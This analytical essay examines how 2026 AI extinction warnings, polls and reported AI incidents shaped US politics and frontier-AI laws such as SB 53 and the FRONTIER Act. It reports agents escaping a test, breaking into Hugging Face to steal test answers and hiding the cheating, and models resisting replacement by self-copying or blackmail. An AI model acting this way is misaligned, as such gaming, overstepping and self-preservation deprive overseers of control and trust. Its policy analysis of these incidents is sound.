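Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. He also accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked previously, of acting irresponsibly.

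By the next day, Evan Hubinger, who still led Anthropic's alignment science team, had endorsed Coxon's claim and added that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he also said that "the risk from present models is low". Axios reported that he acknowledged Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

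Journalists cited view counts for Coxon's post of over 100 million within days and 150 million later. The post contained no risk figure, so these counts do not measure the effect of one. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so fewer people read the post than the counts suggest. Hubinger's reply may have helped the story spread, but people could read and share Coxon's warning without seeing a percentage.

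Other well-known researchers added their support, mostly without giving numbers. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's center for AI standards, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term" and warned that most people could die. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) notes that he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to be made safe, which made his warning more striking. According to The Next Web, Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

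Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". In its announcement of a Senate briefing, Common Dreams gives his usual range as a 10 to 20 percent chance within three decades, or about 3.5 to 7 percent per decade if the risk is constant (1 − 0.9^(1/3) and 1 − 0.8^(1/3)). If Hinton was endorsing Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years, he had become more pessimistic. But his quoted words do not include a time frame, so he may have been repeating the lower end of his usual range.

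Hubinger's figure was clearer than most p(doom) estimates because he specified the death of all humans within ten years. The public still heard it as a safety warning, whereas Axios explained that inside an AI company, 10 percent can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe.

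### How politicians responded

BNN Bloomberg, The Next Web and Common Dreams reported the reactions of politicians and officials over the following days. Senator Van Hollen's reaction appears in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

| Person | Position | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Kelly | Democratic senator, Arizona | "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously" |
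| Ted Cruz | Republican senator, Texas | Called the risk "scary as hell" and pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks" |
| Anna Paulina Luna | Republican representative, Florida | Asked the Speaker of the House for a "special session on AI" |
| Lori Trahan | Democratic representative, Massachusetts | Promoted the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill for oversight of advanced models |
| Chris Van Hollen | Democratic senator, Maryland | Wanted to "pump the brakes" until mandatory safeguards and testing were in place |
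| Bernie Sanders | Independent senator, Vermont | Promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development |
| Donald Trump | President | Had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction |
| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer, Defense Department | Called the reaction a "doom loop" |
| David Sacks | Chair of the president's science and technology advisers | Wanted Anthropic's share offering paused while its former employee's claims were investigated |

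None of the six lawmakers mentioned Hubinger's 10 percent in the remarks reporters quoted. Sanders emphasized who was giving the warning, writing that "the very people building this technology" admitted it could endanger humanity's future. Trahan cited the resignations of safety researchers and models breaking out of their labs. Reporters quoted only a sentence or two from each lawmaker, so some may have used the figure elsewhere, but they evidently did not need it to explain why Congress should act.

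William Lawrence, the Democratic nominee for a House seat in Michigan, did use a percentage. He said that "even a 5% chance" of a bioweapon attack, authoritarians using AI to entrench their power, or a rogue AI bringing down the economy was too great a risk, and that AI development should pause. He used 5 percent as a level of risk the public should refuse to accept, not as anyone's estimate, so his argument would still hold if Hubinger's number were double the true probability.

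The opponents did not offer a lower estimate either. Michael said that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the potential harms. He was not a neutral judge of Anthropic's employees, since the Defense Department was in a legal dispute with the company and had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work elsewhere. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who has often criticized the industry, took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way that AI would kill all humans. His objection is the most useful of these to a legislator, because supporters can answer it by describing a realistic scenario that others can check for flaws.

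Sacks used the warning against Anthropic, where it originated. A year earlier he had blamed distrust of AI on wealthy "doomer" donors. Now he argued that investors should not buy Anthropic's shares until someone had looked into the claims. Axios reported that the offering could value the company at $2 trillion. Sacks's demand didn't depend on whether the risk was 10 percent, because investors would want to know that a senior employee believed it was. The demand also did nothing to regulate AI. An alarming figure can therefore damage one company without helping the case for a law that covers all AI companies.

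### The first two weeks in Congress

Sanders arranged for Hinton, Max Tegmark and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra to brief senators on 16 September. Common Dreams called the event a bipartisan hearing, but it was a private briefing, not a committee proceeding, so there is no public transcript to show whether the experts gave probabilities or how senators responded to them. The speakers included Hinton, the best-known source of a risk figure, and Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in and could explain an actual incident.

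The House was in recess when Coxon resigned. The Senate committee responsible for commerce and technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months, according to Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise, a think tank, whom Common Dreams quoted the day after the post. Cruz, who oversees that committee, had more power than almost any other senator to follow "scary as hell" with a hearing. The schedule shows how little Congress had planned when the warnings came, but it dates from 9 September and does not reflect anything he did later.

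On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they had announced five days before Coxon's post. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that Congress had so far done little to restrain the industry and that the bill faced "long odds" under the Republican majority, which had struggled to agree even on milder rules.

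Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Taken literally, that suggests a higher risk than Hubinger's estimate. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

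*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, contains no risk figure and defines the forbidden systems by what they could do, though Sanders had quoted Hinton's 10 to 20 percent in his data center bill six months earlier. Sanders and Casar announced their proposal before the September warnings, so the warnings cannot explain why they proposed a ban. The warnings could have affected how many people noticed the proposal and how many employees were willing to endorse it.

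### Support for a pause

A poll on the proposed ban came out on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, had asked more than 1,300 likely voters about temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligence. Sixty-eight percent supported the proposal and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and other voters, and 63 percent among Republicans. Common Dreams, which reported the results, paraphrases the question and does not say who, if anyone, commissioned the poll.

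Data for Progress published its poll after Coxon resigned, but it probably did most or all of the interviews before then, since a firm needs time to question 1,300 voters and analyze their answers. The 68 percent figure is therefore better evidence that a ban was already popular than that the warnings changed opinion. AI Impacts has cautioned that Data for Progress may have an agenda, and has said the same of Rethink Priorities and Public First, a London firm.

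Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48 percent thought AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted it to continue for its benefits. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

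Support for some kind of halt was therefore 68, 48 or 30 percent within a single month, mostly because the questions differed. Data for Progress simply asked whether people supported or opposed a proposal. Public First reminded people what they would give up. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate choice, which must have attracted many people who would have accepted a pause if the only alternative had been to carry on. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. These polls give more support to advocates of testing or licensing than to advocates of a ban. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

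### Belief in extinction before and after September

Polls about extinction itself are just as hard to compare. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov poll for Yahoo News conducted eleven months before the warnings. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran three months before the warnings. The table lists these with the two polls from September.

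| Poll | Dates | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico and Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
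| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

Politico's September poll can be used as evidence of either a sharp rise or a sharp fall in public concern, depending on which answers are counted and which poll it is compared with. It found that 63 percent of Americans see at least a moderate risk, which is 36 points above the June result and 10 points above the October one. But someone can see a "moderate" risk without thinking extinction likely. Counting only the people who said "significant" or "almost certain" gives 37 percent, which is 10 points above the June result and 16 points below the October one.

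Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the warnings. In September, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share the pollsters described as little changed since March. This is the closest thing to a fair comparison for 2026, and it suggests that a month of headlines about extinction did not greatly change people's general view of AI. But the question was about everyday life, so people could have become more worried about extinction without changing their answers.

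When asked to choose, 52 percent of Americans in the same poll were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. Coxon and Hubinger had warned mainly about the second danger.

Voters can also believe in the danger without treating it as a priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Twenty-five percent of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. They made up about nine in ten of the 27 percent who thought extinction likely. A lawmaker could reasonably conclude that these voters would not punish inaction. To find out whether the September warnings changed this, pollsters would need to ask again about voters' top issues, not just whether AI frightens them.

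The warnings reached an audience ready to take them seriously. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, while 26 percent thought they were marketing their products. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in those leaders. The two results are compatible, because a person can believe that executives sincerely fear their own technology and trust them less for building it.

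The most important political change may have happened over a longer period. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. Both groups could hear the public warnings, so the warnings alone cannot explain why only liberals became more worried. President Trump's support for the AI industry and his dismissal of existential risk may have reassured conservatives, or turned opposition to AI into a liberal cause.

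Politico's poll showed a smaller gap, with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks "very serious" in late September. Advocates of federal regulation needed Republican votes, but these results suggest that fear was growing mostly among voters whose representatives were already sympathetic.

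### What else could explain the reaction

The September warnings almost certainly set off the burst of political statements, since politicians from both parties spoke up within about 48 hours. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, found no comparable response to four earlier episodes, including the July letter from AI company employees. It is much harder to tell which part of the warnings mattered, or why they drew this response when others had not.

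The figure alone probably doesn't explain the response, because similar ones had been public for years. Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent was well known, and Amodei had given his 25 percent in 2025, but neither drew a response like this one. Hubinger's statement was new because a current employee whose job was to make AI safe gave such a number while admitting that his company had no plan for controlling superintelligence. He said both things together, so nobody can separate the effect of the percentage from that of the admission.

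A resignation was not enough either. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about one million views within 48 hours. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. That may have made him more believable than a chief executive, though Leike and Sharma had also given up their jobs.

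The incidents disclosed since July are a more likely cause of the reaction. By September, AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other companies, so a warning about losing control was no longer entirely hypothetical. Trahan mentioned those escapes, and House members wrote to Speaker Johnson asking for hearings about incidents, not about anyone's estimate. In focus groups, conservatives likewise began to take catastrophe seriously after hearing about Hugging Face. But the incidents had been public for weeks without causing such a reaction, which suggests that they made people receptive and the warnings then gave them a reason to speak.

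Other news followed the warnings almost immediately. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the leading US companies to cooperate in slowing AI development. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Public First began its interviews for Politico the next day. Its respondents could have been reacting to Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei, the incidents or all of them, and comparing the results with even a perfectly matched poll from early September could not have separated these effects.

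Lichtenberg thinks the politics had changed mainly because of data centers. When Hinton left Google in 2023, they were not yet a political issue. By early 2026, a majority of Americans opposed them, and over the summer the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both moved to pause or restrict them. A politician whose voters were already angry about electricity bills had good reason to welcome a warning about the companies behind the data centers. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had also cooled toward AI in general after two years of improvement, and YouGov (2026) reported in May that 71 percent thought AI was developing too fast.

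The midterm elections were also two months away, whereas the extinction statement came out seventeen months before the next federal elections. Candidates have a strong incentive to comment on anything that has reached tens of millions of people, and a post on X commits them to very little. If a member who expressed alarm in September sponsored a bill after November, that would be much better evidence of conviction.

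Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg cites research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on *availability cascades*, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. A cascade can start because a few prominent accounts happen to share a post early, and it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. If that happened here, an almost identical warning could have gone unnoticed a month earlier, whether or not it included a probability.

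Journalists used Hubinger's figure more than lawmakers did. Axios opened with the odds of catastrophe, and SmarterArticles with the claim that a senior researcher put the chance of everyone dying above one in ten. The figure was short and shocking enough for a headline, which probably helped the warnings reach people who do not follow AI.

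## Demonstrated capabilities and incidents as evidence in bills and laws

Since 2025, sponsors of the main AI bills have mostly cited what AI systems have done, in or outside tests, and have rarely cited risk figures. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models in that time, but Congress has not passed a comparable one. Better evidence is only part of the reason for these laws and bills. California's law requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have, and the two House bills that the press linked to a hacking incident in July 2026 were already in draft when the incident became public.

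### California after the veto

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for lacking an empirical basis, he asked a group of experts for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks. The group was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It published a draft in March 2025 and its final report in June. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, quotes the group's finding that the evidence that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the evidence for loss of control, had both grown between the two. The group pointed to "concerning capability jumps" in the companies' own test reports.

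A skeptic can check a claim like this by comparing earlier and later test results, which is impossible with a p(doom). The experts also recommended that policymakers look at *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

Senator Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on their report. In 2024, Assembly staff had opened their analysis of SB 1047 with a warning from AI company employees. A year later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) gave several pages to the results of tests and experiments:

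- Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology needed only an hour to get past chatbots' safeguards and obtain advice about potential pandemic pathogens.
- Researchers altered a drug-design system to favor toxicity, and within six hours it had proposed 40,000 potential chemical weapons.
- Some frontier models had become better at cyberattacks.
- Models in tests had tried to avoid replacement by copying themselves or threatening blackmail, and some had tried to cheat at chess by hacking their opponent.

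The staff still quoted the extinction statement, but only after describing these experiments, and they gave no risk figure. They acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about rogue AI, partly because the body of evidence was "small, albeit growing".

Not all of this evidence supports SB 53. The drug-design system was a specialized tool, whereas the bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The staff did not say how far the students would have got with only a search engine, so the exercise does not measure how much AI added to the risk.

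The tests of misbehaving models most closely match the text of the law. SB 53 lists a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as one of three ways to cause a catastrophe. It also requires companies to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, a requirement that Wiener's office calls a world first.

### Better evidence or lighter duties?

SB 53 became law in 2025. It covers dangers similar to those in SB 1047 but mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing about them.

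| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care, and withhold any model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
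| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of computing, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic | Cautious support | Support |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| First Senate vote | 32 to 1 | 37 to 0 |

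For a company that had spent $200 million on computing, the largest fine for a first violation of SB 1047 would have been 20 times the maximum under SB 53. But the state can fine a company under SB 53 just for failing to publish a required document, whereas a fine under SB 1047 would have required harm or an imminent threat.

The Senate votes do little to explain why SB 53 succeeded. Both bills passed the Senate almost unanimously the first time, and the 37 senators who voted for SB 53 did so before the bill reached its final form.

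The experts reported in June that the evidence of danger had grown. By September, legislators had amended the bill to satisfy opponents, cutting the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropping audits that were due to begin in 2030, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. If the evidence had determined how strict the law was, the amendments should have made it stricter. The evidence may have persuaded legislators that some law was justified, but bargaining determined how strict it was.

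Lighter duties also help explain Anthropic's support. In its letter, the company welcomed disclosure rules in place of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" and said the bill would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed.

The trade associations' arguments also changed, and lighter duties do not fully explain the change. In 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted Representative Lofgren's complaint about "hypothetical existential risks". In 2025, the chamber and two other associations complained that SB 53 failed to address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". They wanted lawmakers to focus on dangerous models regardless of the developer's size, and cited the experts' warning that small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. This may have been a tactic, since covering more companies would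 have created more opponents. Even so, the associations will find it harder to dismiss the risks as hypothetical after calling them "very real" in writing.

### New York, Illinois and the "evidence dilemma"

Like SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires safety frameworks and incident reports and protects whistleblowers. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was stricter than California's law. It allowed 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener. Illinois legislators had passed the bill by early June, so the July incident cannot explain why it was stricter.

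California's staff also relied on the International AI Safety Report, which likewise presents evidence without a single overall probability. Nearly 100 experts from 30 countries wrote it under Yoshua Bengio's leadership. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as job losses. The staff separated harms that had already occurred, such as deepfakes, from less established ones, such as loss of control. Legislators can see from this distinction which dangers have strong evidence, but not how likely the others are.

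The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk at all. This describes the problem fairly but doesn't settle which mistake is worse. To decide that, legislators need at least a rough judgement of how likely the danger is, even if nobody writes it down as a percentage.

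### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally, with some normal restrictions reduced. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. Hugging Face found that the models had reached a limited set of internal data and some credentials, but saw no sign that they had altered the AI models it hosts for the public, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July. Sam Altman called it a "significant security incident", DW reported.

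More than a thousand agents took part. According to Axios, they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI later admitted the agents had also accessed four other services. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems from test environments, and Meta disclosed one.

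The breach is good evidence that a leading company could fail to contain its models and fail to notice promptly that they had escaped. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems seek power or aim to harm people, because the agents were trying to do their assigned task, though by forbidden means.

### What the bills and their sponsors cite

Among the main federal proposals of 2026, only Senator Sanders's data center bill is known to quote a risk figure.

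| Document, 2026 | Evidence its authors cite | Risk figure |
|---|---|---|
| Data center moratorium bill, March | Statements by business leaders and researchers | Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, in the findings |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | The Hugging Face breach and the hacking skills of two Anthropic models, in the press release | None, and the bill has no findings |
| FRONTIER Act, July | The same breach, in one sponsor's statement | None in its definitions, which come where findings usually would |
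| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Incidents at three companies, and the companies' own pledges | None in the announcement or the summary |
| State lawmakers' letter, September | Agents that cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people | None |

On 23 July, Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. In a release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they said the danger "is no longer theoretical" and presented the bill as a response to recent incidents. The only percentage in the release is from a poll, which found 86 percent support for a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* called the Hugging Face breach "the trigger" for the bill, but the posted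 draft is dated 13 July, three days before the company disclosed the breach. Sanders had likewise announced his data center policy before he added Hinton's figure to the bill. In both cases, the sponsors used the evidence to promote a policy they had already chosen.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to slow or shut down any model that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earns them at least $500 million a year. After a "covered incident", the secretary of homeland security could order a company to do so, with fines of up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed.

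The Hugging Face breach might not have been a covered incident, because the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the breach began in a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended once the models entered another company's systems, but OpenAI could argue that it was still under way. The drafters may not have considered such a case, since the draft predates the news.

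The other definitions also give mixed results for the same breach. Under SB 53, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, which this breach did not. SB 53's rule on deception might still apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking and not trying to provoke deception, but the deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The federal FRONTIER Act borrows much of SB 53's wording but drops the condition about death or injury, so the breach would very probably count under that bill.

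Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues, also on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, collects their statements. Only Erin Houchin of Indiana described the breakout, which had come to light "just this week". The others mostly spoke of innovation, clear rules and the need for a national standard. This bill also grew out of work done before the breach. In early June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* had described a draft of the wider package, the Great American AI Act.

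The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains no estimate of the chance of catastrophe in its definitions, but complying with it would require one. The largest developers would have to hire independent auditors, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines this as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both.

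Suppose a model is certain to bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the auditors compared only the expected benefit with the expected cost, they could accept any probability of disaster below 5 percent (50/1,000). If a model was valuable enough, this test could permit a far higher risk than aviation regulators would. It would also move the argument over probabilities from public debate into auditors' reports, where the estimate would at least concern a particular model.

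The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to replace a "patchwork" of state rules with a uniform national standard, and the June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Several AI safety groups opposed the draft. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, thought its auditing rules were even stronger than those in Illinois, but noted that states would no longer be able to tighten their own.

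Sanders and Representative Casar relied more heavily on incidents. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they listed escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and criticized OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to discover its own. They also quoted three messages from the agents, including "We should obey collective". According to the release, the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, so three striking ones are weak evidence of how the agents typically behaved.

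The bill would also base legal limits on capabilities that AI systems have shown. Roll Call reports that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Regulators can test for these more easily than for superintelligence itself. But the deception criterion is very easy to meet. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 told a worker it had hired online that it was a person with poor eyesight. Unless the bill defines deception narrowly, it could ban models that people use every day.

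The same incidents can support very different laws. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which calls for voluntary guidelines on using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, endorsed the Kill Switch Act but not the ban, because it wanted "a more measured approach". Lawmakers responding to an incident still have to decide how much of the industry to restrict, just as they would after hearing a risk figure.

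The sponsors of the three state laws even used the incidents to call for an agreement among AI companies, separate from any law. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called the agents' behavior "a warning shot to us all". The sponsors asked companies to pace development until safety research had overtaken the race for more capable systems, and to let third parties verify the agreement. They did not see this as a replacement for government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. They thus came close to admitting that their own laws, the strictest in any state, are not enough.

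Congress has moved slowly. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In late November, Lieu still hoped to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ended (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*).

### The Trump administration's actions in June 2026

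The federal government acted much faster when officials became worried about particular models. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of frontier models, with early access to those that have advanced hacking abilities. Transformer called this a victory for White House and Treasury officials over David Sacks, who had tried to stop the order. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thought the order was a mistake and saw it as preparation for a licensing system. He also objected that the administration was keeping the details classified.

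On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for several weeks. The government had concluded that their safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyber incidents, as Lieu wrote in an article promoting his bill. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials found that it had capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

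These were probably the strongest restrictions the US government had placed on AI models, and they came from an administration whose president later said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. Officials could act on the danger of cyberattacks without taking any view on extinction. The administration's dispute with Anthropic might also have influenced the June directive, but it would not explain why the administration held back OpenAI's model.

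Lieu thought the episode showed a gap in the law. The government had used a trade rule not designed for AI emergencies. The rule defined no risk thresholds and offered no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. A capability can therefore prompt quick action without producing a settled rule. And if the government keeps its tests secret, outsiders can't check its conclusions any better than they can check a p(doom) estimate.

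### Objections to tests and incidents as evidence

One objection is that researchers stage many of the alarming tests. In the best-known blackmail experiment, they gave the model a motive and the compromising information. California's staff conceded that the behavior they described had occurred "in research settings".

Whether researchers prompted a model's behavior matters more for some dangers than for others. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a weapon, it hardly matters that the researchers asked for the help, because a terrorist would ask too. For loss of control, it matters a great deal whether a model would misbehave without being set up to do so. The Hugging Face breach is stronger evidence on that question because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not trying to make them escape. However, OpenAI had reduced the models' normal restrictions, so the breach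 does not show how often ordinary products would do the same.

Lawmakers have partly accepted this objection. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both exclude deception that a developer deliberately provokes in a test, so a company would not have to report the blackmail experiment that helped make the case for SB 53. The exclusion is sensible, because companies would run fewer demanding tests if every bad result counted as an incident.

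Critics can also object that stealing the answers to a test is a long way from killing everyone. They are right, and Bayes' rule shows why one incident need not change a person's p(doom) much. Someone who starts at 10 percent might think a breach like this was certain to happen at some point if AI is heading for catastrophe, but also 80 percent likely if it is not. The breach then multiplies their initial odds of 1 to 9 by 1/0.8, which raises their estimate only to about 12 percent. If they had thought a breach just 20 percent likely without a catastrophe ahead, their estimate would rise to about 36 percent. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts of the breach and draw very different conclusions, depending on how likely they thought it was in a safe world.

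Supporters of the bills can reply that they do not need to prove that AI could cause extinction. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act address incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Supporters of such laws need only show that companies sometimes lose control of systems that are good at hacking. This reply is less helpful to supporters of a ban on superintelligence, who need to convince people of a far greater danger than any incident so far. When Sanders presented the ban, he spoke of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, according to Roll Call.

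A third objection, raised by the people who fear catastrophe most, is that lawmakers who wait for incidents may act too late, particularly if the first serious loss of control is irreversible. SB 53 illustrates the problem, because late amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A model could escape its developer's control and be contained before it harmed anyone, and the state might never learn of it.

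The FRONTIER Act's broader definition would bring more near misses to regulators' attention. California's experts had recommended mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users to build the evidence. They compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about lung cancer. Relying on incidents as evidence has a similar weakness, because the companies usually know about them first. Hugging Face had its own reasons to report the July intrusion, but an escape that harms no outsider could easily stay secret unless the law requires a report.

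### Using figures and incidents together

Within six months, Sanders went from quoting Hinton's figure to citing incidents and broken promises. He made more drastic demands without citing numbers, so he evidently did not think a stronger policy needed a risk figure. But the incidents were new in September, and any politician would have used them.

In the press release for the Kill Switch Act, Lieu and Moran talked about rogue models and hacking, while Connor Leahy of ControlAI welcomed the bill and added that "more work is needed" on the risk of human extinction. Moran, who said that AI "should" keep advancing, did not have to endorse Leahy's view to get ControlAI's support.

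Engagious's focus groups suggest that incidents can also make warnings of catastrophe more believable. But nobody appears to have tested whether adding a risk figure to an incident strengthens the message or makes it seem exaggerated. It might seem exaggerated if listeners don't see the connection between an incident such as stolen test answers and a one in five chance of extinction.

Incident reports could eventually improve estimates of p(doom). From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If reporting is reliable, forecasters could use the summaries to estimate how often models escape or deceive their developers. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI risk has no reference class, and these records would supply one for some of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe. The records would not show how likely an escaped model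 is to kill everyone, so any p(doom) would still depend partly on judgement.
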